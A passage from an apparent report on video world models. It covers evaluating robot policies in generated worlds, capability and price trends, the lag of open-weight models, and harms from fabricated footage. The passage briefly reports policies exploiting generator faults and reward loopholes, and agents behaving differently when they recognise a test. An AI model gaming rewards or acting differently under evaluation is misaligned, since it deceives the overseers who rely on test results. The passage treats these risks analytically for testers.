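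| *PrimeSim* | Simulator | Eight policies, 300 starting positions each | 0.99 |

The 0.98 comes from an easier test than the one Choromanski and colleagues ran. The generator received the actions each policy had already taken, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The policy never had to react to a generated frame, so an early error in the picture couldn't lead it into a wrong move. Replaying actions also can't replace real trials if the actions have to come from those trials.

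In *PrimeSim*, the policies reacted to generated frames, and their success rates ranged from 29% to 85%. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but a developer often has to choose between two versions that differ by only a few percentage points.

Several results suggest that generators underrate strong policies and overrate weak ones. In *PrimeSim*, a second world model used as a baseline underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. In *DreamTrue*, the baseline generator overrated weak policies because it often turned a failed grasp into a successful one. A line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never actually succeeds. The paper's improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

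*Inertial Video World Models* (2026) shows both effects in a drawer task:

| Policy | Generated success (%) | Success on a real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of training | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Second | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| Third | 58.3 | 79.7 |
| Fully trained | 69.4 | 87.1 |

The order is right, but the second and third policies are nearly tied in the generated world. Each policy had 36 generated trials, and these two succeeded in 20 and 21 of them, so one different outcome would have produced a tie. On the real robot they were about 17 points apart. The real figures come from separate trials with different starting positions, so the table can't show whether any individual generated run was right.

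Other generators rank policies in the wrong order. In one version tested in *Compression Forcing* (2026), a weaker policy scored higher than the fully trained one, while two versions that compressed the video differently ranked them correctly. Agreement with real results can also depend on the task. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training a world model on physical state as well as pictures raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. The gains were largest for handling test tubes and blocks and minimal for a Rubik's Cube, where the model already did nearly as well as possible. A tester therefore needs real trials of the same kind of task before relying on a published correlation.

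### A right ranking with wrong success rates

Suppose a warehouse has three policies for packing boxes and tests them in a generated world. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Generated success (%) | Real success (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| B | 75 | 50 | +25 |
| C | 55 | 20 | +35 |

The ranking is perfect, the MMRV is zero and the correlation is above 0.99, but the predicted success rates are wrong by almost 27 percentage points on average. If the warehouse expects policy A to fail on 100 of 1,000 boxes, it will get 300 failures.

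The ranking survives because the errors are similar. If G is the generated rate, R the real rate and b the error, then

G_A − G_B = (R_A − R_B) + (b_A − b_B)

For A and B, this gives 20 − 5 = 15 points, so A stays ahead. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) makes this argument formally. A ranking depends on the difference between the two errors, while the accuracy of each success rate depends on its whole error.

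A correct ranking is enough for a developer to choose which version to keep training or to try first on the real robot, or to find which change in the scene causes the most trouble. Runway presents its robot tests as a way to rank policies and describes accurate success rates as future work. A ranking can't show whether a robot is good enough to use, how many people should stand by to correct it, or whether it beats a human packer.

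To get a usable success rate, the tester can combine many generated trials with a few real ones. *RACE* (2026) describes earlier methods that do this with paired trials. One version works like this:

estimate = generated rate over many trials + average of (real − generated) over the paired trials

Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of 2,000 generated trials. The tester repeats 50 of them on the real robot, where A succeeds 34 times, compared with 44 times in the generated versions. The success rate on the real robot is 20 percentage points lower, so the tester subtracts 20 points from 90% and estimates a real success rate of 70%.

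The saving in real trials depends on how often the paired outcomes match. If they disagree in 12 of the 50 pairs, the estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 50 real trials alone would have given 13, so the generated trials added almost no precision. If the outcomes disagreed in only five pairs, always because the generated robot succeeded and the real one failed, the margin would be about 8 points. Real trials alone would need nearly twice as many runs to match that. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* similarly concludes that a world model whose errors cancel out on average doesn't necessarily reduce the number of real trials needed to confirm a ranking.

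### Scenes in a conventional physics engine

When a robot is tested in a generated video, someone has to judge from the picture whether it grasped a cup, because the video has no record of where the cup is. A physics engine stores the position of every object, so a program can check the grasp directly, and objects don't change just because the robot looks away.

*Awomo-SimDataEngine* (2026) describes an automated way to build such scenes from a photograph, using the Unravel method, or from a text description. For a cupboard or fridge, the system generates the separate parts and works out how they should be joined. It then moves each joint in the simulator Isaac Sim while a video-reading model checks for collisions and movement in the wrong direction. If a check fails, the system sends the problem back to the component that can fix it, for a limited number of attempts. This addresses the missing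 hinges that made many tasks in ScIntBench impossible.

The system then has scripted controllers carry out tasks in the finished scenes and keeps the successful runs as training examples. Adding these examples raised a robot policy's success rate from 77.2% to 89.4% on LIBERO-Plus, a test that runs on a different physics engine. Both rates are for the best saved version of each policy. Success rose by almost 32 points on tasks with new goals, but by less on long tasks. The experiment took place entirely in simulation. It shows that the scenes are useful for training, but it did not test whether success rates in them match a real robot's.

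Soft materials and liquids are hard to simulate in a physics engine. Choromanski and colleagues add that making a simulator look enough like the real cameras can take months. A video generator avoids most of this work because it can start from a photograph. It is therefore better suited to testing whether a policy copes with a new background or unfamiliar object, while a physics engine is better for testing whether a gripper applies the right force. Developers can also combine the two. Wu and colleagues describe OmniDreams, which generates the camera images for a driving simulator while conventional software handles the traffic and physics.

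### Agents that exploit the generator's errors

Suppose the warehouse in the example adds a fourth policy, D, which succeeds in 45% of real trials. D tends to close its gripper just beside the box, and the generator shows this as a successful grasp. D scores 95% in the generated world, ahead of A. The ranking is now wrong because the generator's errors are no longer similar across policies.

A policy trained in the generated world can learn such tricks. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that policies may exploit visual faults, loopholes in the reward and contact that never happened. It concludes that a world model with these faults may still be good enough to rank policies over short runs, but isn't safe for training them without supervision.

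*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text adventure that a language model simulated. When the agent tried to dance in a closet, the simulated game replied that dancing was impossible there but awarded ten points. The agent took the points as evidence and tried singing next.

Testers can guard against this by training a policy in one generated world and testing it in another, or in a physics engine, because a trick that depends on one generator's faults is less likely to work elsewhere. They should also watch the highest-scoring runs and repeat some of them on a real robot. These precautions matter most for unusual policies. Wu and colleagues note that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that visits new situations, even if nobody trained it to exploit the simulator.

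### Judges with the same blind spots

Large tests usually need an AI model to score the videos, and a model trained on footage similar to the generator's may miss the generator's physical errors. Ma and colleagues had people score generated robot videos from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant the video showed the same outcome as the real trial. An image-reading model trained on these scores matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one point on 99.2%.

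The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because scoring a 1 as a 2, or the reverse, changes the verdict on the outcome. Some of the 11% of videos with a one-point error may therefore have the wrong verdict. An AI judge's ratings of physical contact between robot and object had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11) with the human ratings. Two measures of visual stability did even worse because they reward stillness, as the consistency scores for long video do.

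Testers should therefore check a judge against human judgments before using it. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested its judge on 48 real robot episodes, half successes and half failures. This is a sensible minimum, but real footage doesn't contain physical errors such as a cup merging with a gripper, so the check should also include generated videos in which people have found such errors.

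Using one family of models for every role makes the problem worse. Genie 4 relies on Gemini models to keep its worlds coherent. If Gemini also controls the agent and judges the result, the same mistake may go unnoticed in all three roles. A judge from another developer helps somewhat. The test doesn't need a judge where a physics engine can measure the outcome directly.

A world model can also predict correctly that a policy will fail but get the cause wrong. If the real robot drops a cup and the generated one never reaches it, both runs count as failures, but a developer who tries to fix the reach will be solving the wrong problem. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce why a policy fails, when it fails and which changes to the scene turn success into failure, all of which matter for repairing the policy. The seven models it tested had substantial gaps.

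### Agents that can tell it is a test

A language-model agent may behave more carefully when it recognises that it is being tested. Generated worlds contain many clues, such as garbled signs, objects that change while out of view and sessions that end after a few minutes. A simple robot policy can't recognise a test, but it may still act differently because generated frames don't look quite like the images from its own cameras.

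A tester can measure how visible these clues are by showing the agent matched real and generated clips and asking which is which. If it is right about half the time, it is guessing. The test must use the agent's own inputs, because an agent that can examine every pixel may notice things that people miss. Even if the agent can't tell the clips apart, the tester should compare what it does from the same starting point in the real and generated settings.

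This problem affects good results more than bad ones. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards to look for unsafe behaviour, and kept only those in which the danger depended on both the picture and the request. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot reached for it and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the researchers repeated the scenes with a real robot and props. Testers can confirm a dangerous action in a generated world in this way. Safe behaviour there justifies only a cautious trial on real hardware, because the agent may have recognised the test or the generator may never have produced the situation in which it fails.

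## How fast the capabilities advance and how far open weights trail

Scores for these systems go out of date quickly, and press releases rarely put new scores in context. If a company announces 15-second video clips, a buyer needs to know how long clips were a year ago and what competitors offer now. A dated record of a few fixed measures lets the buyer make that comparison.

### From release news to a trend

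Each entry in the record needs a date, a value, the name of whoever measured it and a note on whether the weights are open. The date should be the day outsiders got access, which was 72 days after the announcement for Atlas and 23 days after it for Genie 4.

The value has to mean the same thing in every row. For image reasoning, V*, the test of small details in large photographs, has scores from both 2025 and 2026:

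| Year of result | System | Access | Score on V* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pixel Reasoner | Open | 84 |
| 2025 | DeepEyes | Open | 85.6 |
| 2026 | Beacon | Open | 89.0 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 89.0 |

The open models gained about five points on V*, which is within the margin of error for a 191-question test. V* is therefore nearly useless for tracking further progress. A tester should switch to a harder test and run both for a while, so that the two sets of results overlap. HR-Bench at 8K still separates open from closed models, since Beacon trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than four points.

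Video needs two measures, the longest clip from a single pass and the longest rollout. In the next two tables, "research" means that a paper describes the system. Readers should check that its weights are available before counting it as open.

| Date | System | Access | Measure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Base generator of Self Forcing | Open | Single pass | 5 seconds |
| July 2026 | MiniMax H3 | Open | Single pass | 15 seconds |
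| July 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | Closed | Single pass | 30 seconds |
| 2025 | Self-Forcing++ | Research | Rollout | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| 2026 | Rolling Sink | Research | Rollout | 30 minutes |
| 2026 | SolarWM | Research | Rollout | Hours, according to its developers |

Open single-pass clips tripled in length in about a year, and the closed Seedance 2.5 makes clips twice as long as that. The rollouts seem to have grown much faster, but their lengths are hard to compare. Counting only videos with published scores would cut Rolling Sink's entry to five minutes and SolarWM's to one.

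For 3D scenes, the number of photographs and the time per scene look like natural measures:

| Date | System | Access | Photographs | Time per scene | Where the viewer can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SHARP | Open | 1 | Under 1 second | Best within half a metre |
| 2026 | ABot-3DWorld 0 | Research | 1 | About 22 minutes | Around the scene |
| September 2026 | Atlas | Closed | 1, or 2 to 3 for a faithful copy | No figure | Around the scene |

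Time per scene is a fair comparison only between systems that let the viewer move equally far. The later ABot-3DWorld 0 takes more than a thousand times as long per scene as SHARP, but the two systems do different jobs.

### The arithmetic of price

Price can also show a trend, as long as the money buys the same score each time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a study by the research group Epoch AI. It recorded the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter. After a year, 0.53⁴ or about one thirteenth of it is left, so the time it takes to halve is

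12 × ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months

At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $280 in six months and $77 in a year.

The cost of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost drops by 66% per quarter, halving every 1.9 months. Two years later, it drops by 32% per quarter, halving every 5.4 months, so the slower rate is the better one for budgeting for an older capability. Single examples can overstate the typical decline. The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, fell 725-fold in under 18 months, which is about 80-fold per year and six times the average rate.

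Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in cost at between 5-fold and 10-fold, which would halve the cost every 3.6 to 5.2 months. It also cites an analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A lower cost for the same score does not always make a product cheaper. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the cost of training the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold per year, and that customers pay for a whole product.

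None of Epoch's five tests covers video, and there is a technical reason to expect a different rate there. A language model can become cheaper by reaching the same answer with fewer tokens. A video generator has to produce every frame. In the model card for its generator H3, MiniMax gives figures that work out at one token for every 32 by 32 pixels and four frames. A widescreen clip at 768p and 24 frames per second therefore needs about

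43 × 24 × 6 ≈ 6,200 tokens per second

or 93,000 for 15 seconds, however simple the scene. Developers can save a lot by cutting the number of denoising steps, as NVIDIA did when it went from 35 to 4 for Lyra 2.0. But they can't repeat that saving, because a generator needs at least one step.

Published prices allow a rough check. The firm Artificial Analysis ranks video models by blind votes and lists their prices per minute of video. Its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, in a version from about August 2026, gives grok-imagine-video, released in January, a rating of 1,076 and a price of $4.20. Seven months after the model's release, no cheaper model had reached its rating, so the price of that quality hadn't fallen.

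If the bar is 1,084, only Google's Veo 3.1 reached it in January, at $24 per minute. Gemini Omni Flash, from May, costs $6, so the price fell fourfold over the same seven months. At Epoch's rate, it would have fallen 4.5-fold. Moving the bar by eight points, barely more than the margin of error on each rating, changed the result from no fall to almost the language-model rate. The list also shows current prices instead of launch prices, so it misses any cuts in between. There isn't yet enough data to give a yearly figure for video.

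### The open models of late 2026

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro under the permissive MIT licence on 21 September. The model accepts text, images, audio and video. *'Better than DeepSeek': Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro debuts as the top open weights model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' general index, the best result for an open model at the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 39 and V4.1 Pro 36. Xiaomi reports spending about $2.62 million on the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model practised long tasks with tools.

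Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took the lead among open models within weeks. Moonshot launched it on 24 October and published the weights by 4 November. According to IT之家's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 正式发布*, the model has about three trillion parameters and can turn a sketch or a single reference picture into a 3D object by writing scripts for Blender and other design programs.

Few people can run a model of that size. The weights of its predecessor, Kimi K3, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. The much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time and works with programs such as Ollama that run models on personal computers, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It accepts text, images and video, and its Apache 2.0 licence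 allows commercial use.

Tools bring open-weight models close to the closed leaders on some visual tasks. BenchCAD asks a model to rebuild a 3D object from pictures of it by writing design code. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.7% with tools, compared with 96.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi's error rate of 7.3% was almost twice Opus 5.5's 3.8%. The figures come from Moonshot's own announcement.

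Tools help most when the answer depends on something the model can fetch or enlarge. They let open agents match or beat Google's closed models on web search and hard visual search, but not on the very large images in HR-Bench.

### How many months behind

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. It uses an Artificial Analysis index that keeps its tests fixed over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 by then.

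The lag also depends on the day someone measures it. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, has grown by a day every day since, and will shrink only when a better open model appears. A tester should therefore compare models by their lag at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, so the lag has not narrowed steadily. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

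In June, Dborin (2026) fitted a trend line to the lags of open-weight models on a similar index in *Prediction*, and it projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the projection. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of three months.

Other methods give similar or longer lags. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind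 on cyber* puts the lag at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

Open-weight language models on a hosted service probably trail closed ones by about three to seven months, depending on the skill. The lag is longer on hardware that people own. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best one for a single graphics card scored 23 points below. None of these estimates measures image reasoning separately or covers video or 3D scenes.

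### MiniMax H3

The Chinese company MiniMax closed most of the gap in video when it published the weights of its H3 model in July 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked H3 first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video, as The Decoder reported in *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. H3 has 33 billion weights, accepts text, pictures, video and sound, and makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo audio.

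On the image-to-video leaderboard with audio, H3 has a rating of 1,184, just below the 1,191 of the best closed model, Seedance 2.0. The best earlier open model, LTX-2.3 Fast, has 955. At these ratings, viewers would prefer H3 to Seedance 2.0 in 49% of comparisons, compared with about 20% for LTX-2.3 Fast. On the leaderboard without audio, other open models were already closer to the top.

What people could download was only part of H3. MiniMax describes the full system as three modules:

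- H3-Context-IR turns the user's request and reference material into a detailed, structured script.
- H3-Base makes the video from that script at 768p.
- H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the video and the original request back into the model to make a 2K version.

MiniMax released only H3-Base for download. It says that the script module relies on several hosted models and services, and that the 2K module is too complex to publish yet. The company calls the script module critical to the final output, and the 2K module restores small text and fine detail. Users can access both through MiniMax's online service. If the videos in the vote came from that service, H3's rating applies to the whole system, and H3-Base alone may deserve a lower one.

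The Decoder reports that the licence also limits commercial use of H3 to companies with less than $20 million in revenue. But *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), from Comfy, the official reseller of MiniMax licences, says that anyone who runs H3 on their own hardware for commercial work should get a licence, and mentions the $20 million threshold only for MiniMax's music model. A small studio should ask for a written answer on whether it needs a licence before it ships anything.

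The licence also excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, according to the clause Shinku quotes in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, on the model's discussion page. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax says it excluded the first three because rules on AI video are unsettled, and the United States because of its copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. It adds that it can enforce safeguards on its own servers but not on copies that others run, which is why the online service remains available everywhere. People in the excluded regions can apply for a licence, but one commenter pointed out that the form requires a company name, which a hobbyist may not have.

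Comfy, whose program ComfyUI runs image and video generators on personal computers, supported H3 on the day of its release. About 40% of the weights only adjust the network's signals during denoising, and Comfy replaced them with a table of precomputed values. It also stored the other weights at lower precision. These changes cut the memory H3 needs from 123.6 to 42.5 gigabytes. ComfyUI moves parts of the model in and out of the graphics card's memory as needed, so H3 can run on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card.

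Within days, H3 was usable on cheap hardware. In *MiniMax H3 video vae int8 convrot and 8-step Turbo LoRA*, a user reported that an RTX 3060 with 12 gigabytes of memory took 4.5 minutes to generate a five-second clip at 864 by 480 pixels, using an add-on that reduces denoising to eight steps. At that speed, one minute of footage would take 54 minutes, and each frame has only about 40% of the pixels of H3's normal output. Other developers wrote *OpenH3-IR*, a free replacement for the missing script module. Nobody in these reports compared the results with MiniMax's own service.

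### The nearest equivalent in 3D

No similar public vote compares open and closed 3D scene generators. The closest comparison is the Orbia benchmark, in which SolarWM-H3 came first overall, well ahead of Google's closed Genie 3. Huang and colleagues appear to have built SolarWM-H3 on MiniMax H3, given its name and 33 billion weights. If so, the release of an open video model led within months to a generator of explorable places that beat a closed one.

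Apple's SHARP is the better comparison for someone who wants a finished scene on their own computer, though only within its short range. How far open systems trail the best closed one is unknown, because Orbia does not include Atlas.

General-purpose models may also narrow the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro can already write the code for an object that a scene generator would otherwise have to create, and Xiaomi demonstrates MiMo building playable 3D worlds from text, pictures or video. These are the companies' own demonstrations, and BenchCAD provides little evidence about whole scenes because it covers single objects.

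### Where the trends go wrong

Companies choose which results to publish. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro mixes outside tests with several of the company's own, such as Kimi Code Bench, whose results outsiders can't easily check. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy. These numbers may still be accurate, but a trend built only from such sources will tend to favor the publishers.

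Scores can also change because the tests change. Before September 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis general index was about 63. The firm then changed the set of tests, and afterwards Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53. Comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that AI got worse that month, when it had improved. Preference votes can also disagree. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that at one point a voting site ranked Seedance 2.0 narrowly ahead of HappyHorse-1.0, while Artificial Analysis ranked HappyHorse ahead in three of four categories. A model's rating can also depend on the category. HappyHorse-1.0 has 1,084 on the image-to-video leaderboard but 1,211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

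Old tests become less useful as scores approach 100%. The remaining errors may be faults in the questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in 2% of one widely used mathematics test and 42% of another. A three-point gap is not good evidence of a difference in ability on a test where a tenth of the answer key is wrong. A saturated test can also make open models appear to have caught up, because the closed leader has no room left to improve. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore argue against judging models from every period on a single set of tests, since each benchmark suits the period it was made in.

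New tests have the opposite problem because they lack results for older models, and published comparisons often leave out the newest ones. Beacon, for example, was evenly matched with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 4 has since come out. Whoever keeps the record can fill some of these gaps by running the same private questions on each new release and on one old open model as a control. The old model's weights never change, so if its score changes by more than chance, the test has changed. A closed model can't be the control because its owner can alter it without changing its name.

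## Fabricated footage

Cheap generators and downloadable models also help people who want to deceive or humiliate others. People faked footage long before these tools existed, so the important measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person who wants to do harm can do with a tool than without it. Counts of harm rarely measure uplift, because they seldom record which tool someone used or what would have happened without it.

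### The harm on record

The FBI's annual report on online crime included AI for the first time in its 2025 edition. Victims filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These made up about 2% of all online crime complaints and 4% of losses, based on PPC Land's totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million.

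The FBI warns that its count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A victim who never suspected a fake would have no reason to mention AI. The count covers cloned voices, false profiles and forged identity documents as well as videos of public figures or relatives, so the loss due to video alone is unknown. The count is of complaints rather than investigated cases, and it can't show how often a faked face persuaded someone who would otherwise have kept the money.

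False war footage is easier to trace. In the first two weeks of the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI fakes, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. One video that seemed to show missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in over 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views, according to TechBriefly (2026), citing the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify. Copeland, a reporter on that team, estimates that AI fakes about the war drew hundreds of millions of views in total. View counts don't measure how many people believed the fakes.

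Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The total comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It carried an AI disclaimer, but only 27% of the 220 AI ads the project had found by 11 October did, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The $187 million covers AI ads of every kind, including obvious satire, so it measures use rather than harm.

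Sexual images of real people have the clearest victims. Over 11 days around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images on the social network X, including 23,000 that seemed to show children. The estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which used an AI tool to sort 20,000 images, found that 65% were sexualised and applied that share to all 4.6 million that Grok had made. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images that users made from text alone, so it doesn't show how many victims there were.

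HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026) reports that in a survey of more than 7,200 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, 7% had experienced at least one form of AI-generated sexual image abuse. Of those, 87% said they had lost something as a result, such as their health, a relationship or a job. The survey relies on people knowing that the images exist.

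Much of this abuse involves still images, but video is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Its total for images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029. That implies the number of stills fell by about a third, from about 7,000 to 4,600, while videos grew to over 40% of the total. The number of stills then rose again, and the foundation found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 alone, as Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

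Some claims about fabricated footage are forecasts and should be treated separately. A Republican strategist in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) predicts that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from others. The Internet Watch Foundation quotes an offender who expects AI agents to make whole films within a year or two. Neither has happened yet. The NHPR article also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, but this measures concern, not whether deepfakes had an effect.

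### How well people spot generated video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with clips of one person speaking in public, made by seven recent generators. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, each judged 30 muted five-second clips, half of them fake. Some clips came from DF26 and the rest from two older collections. The test included 232 sessions from an estimated 118 people.

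The volunteers identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections. They recognised 73 to 76% of the real clips in all three. Because the same people did the same task, the lower rate for DF26 fakes must come mainly from the clips.

The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", still goes too far. The 52.6% rate is better than guessing, because the volunteers called only 24% of the real DF26 clips fake. If they had seen no difference, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake too. They did about that badly with one generator, the open model LTX 2.3, when it started from a frame of real video. They caught 25.2% of those clips, although this figure rests on 107 answers and has a margin of error of about eight points.

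Other studies with different clips and viewers give similar overall results. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed muted clips of everyday scenes to 973 American adults. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 reviewers judge clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, each generated from the first frame of a real video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested 87 people on scenes from nature, film and history.

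| Study | People | Generated clips spotted (%) | Real clips recognised (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | 52.6 | 76.0 | 64 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57 | 64 | 60 |

In August 2025, *FakeParts* had reported 75.3% accuracy for 80 people. Its clips came from earlier generators and many were only partly altered, so the gap isn't a clean measure of progress.

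Averages also understate what a forger can do, because a forger can post the best clip and delete the rest. Liang and colleagues found 633 fakes, about one in 25, that all five reviewers took for real.

Viewers who judge by eye will also reject a lot of real footage as fake. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 clips in a feed are fake and people judge them as accurately as the DF26 volunteers did. They would flag 26 of the fakes and 228 of the 950 real clips, so only about one flagged clip in ten would be fake. In Liang and colleagues' test, real crisis footage was judged to be generated 23% of the time.

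People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can spot fake clips. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% right but had expected to get 59%. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips they believed were real, though this correlation doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing. All these studies asked people to look for fakes, which someone scrolling through a feed usually doesn't do.

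### What each new ability adds

Short silent clips already allowed a lot of deception, so a claim that a newer ability adds to the danger needs its own evidence. That evidence is strongest for the ability to start from a real photograph, which makes it easier to produce sexual videos of a particular person or a false continuation of a real event. Shykula and colleagues tested three open video generators, starting each from text and from a real frame. Viewers recognized 45.4% of LTX 2.3's clips as fake when it started from text and 25.2% when it started from a real frame. For Wan 2.2, the rate fell from 52.1% to 33.6%. For HunyuanVideo 1.5, it barely changed.

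Sarfraz and colleagues found the opposite. Their viewers recognized 79% of the clips made from an image as fake, and 43% of those made from text. But the text clips came from Google's Veo 3 and the image clips from an older Lightricks model, so the study compares generators as well as input types. The DF26 comparison is the better guide because it holds the generator constant.

Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok in November 2026, alleging that a "spicy mode" could turn a photograph of a real person into a nude image or video, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026). The company says it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation has also seen offenders discuss turning photographs of real children into video.

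A lower price makes it easier to produce fakes in bulk. One campaign ad maker says that a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. The growth in AI ads is consistent with this, but the generators also improved over the same period, so price doesn't explain all of the growth. Cheaper clips aren't necessarily less convincing. LTX 2.3 was the fastest of the three open generators, at about three minutes per clip on one data-centre chip, and its clips fooled the most people.

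**Local use** removes the provider's filter. Shykula and colleagues made their official-statement scenes with open models because the platform's restrictions ruled out the four commercial generators. A provider can also change its rules after release, but nobody can do this for copies that people have already downloaded. When X limited Grok's image tool to paying users in January 2026, the number of images dropped significantly, according to The New York Times (2026).

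The largest count of sexualised images comes from Grok, a hosted service, so a popular provider with a weak filter can do as much damage as a model run at home with no filter. Open generators may also be less convincing than closed ones. Liang and colleagues' reviewers caught 68.6% of the clips from four open generators and 52.9% of those from five closed ones.

**Sound** lets a forger make people appear to say things they never said, which matters most for fraud and politics. In Texas, a Republican committee's video showed the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico reading out his old tweets and voicing comments he never made. The FBI lists cloned voices among scam tools, but a cloned voice also works over the phone without video. The experiments don't show how much sound adds, because Shykula, Xue, Sarfraz and their colleagues all muted their clips.

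Longer generated video could help someone fake a long interview or an unbroken "eyewitness" recording. There is little evidence so far that it has made any harm easier to cause. None of the counts break fakes down by length, and an editor can assemble a 30-second ad from short shots. Long takes are also riskier for the forger, because drift gives a careful viewer more chances to notice a face or street changing.

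Camera control would let a forger show one false event from several sides. The documented war fakes above are single clips or altered images, so this harm is only a possibility for now. It still matters because it would affect a method that investigators rely on.

### Three videos of one explosion

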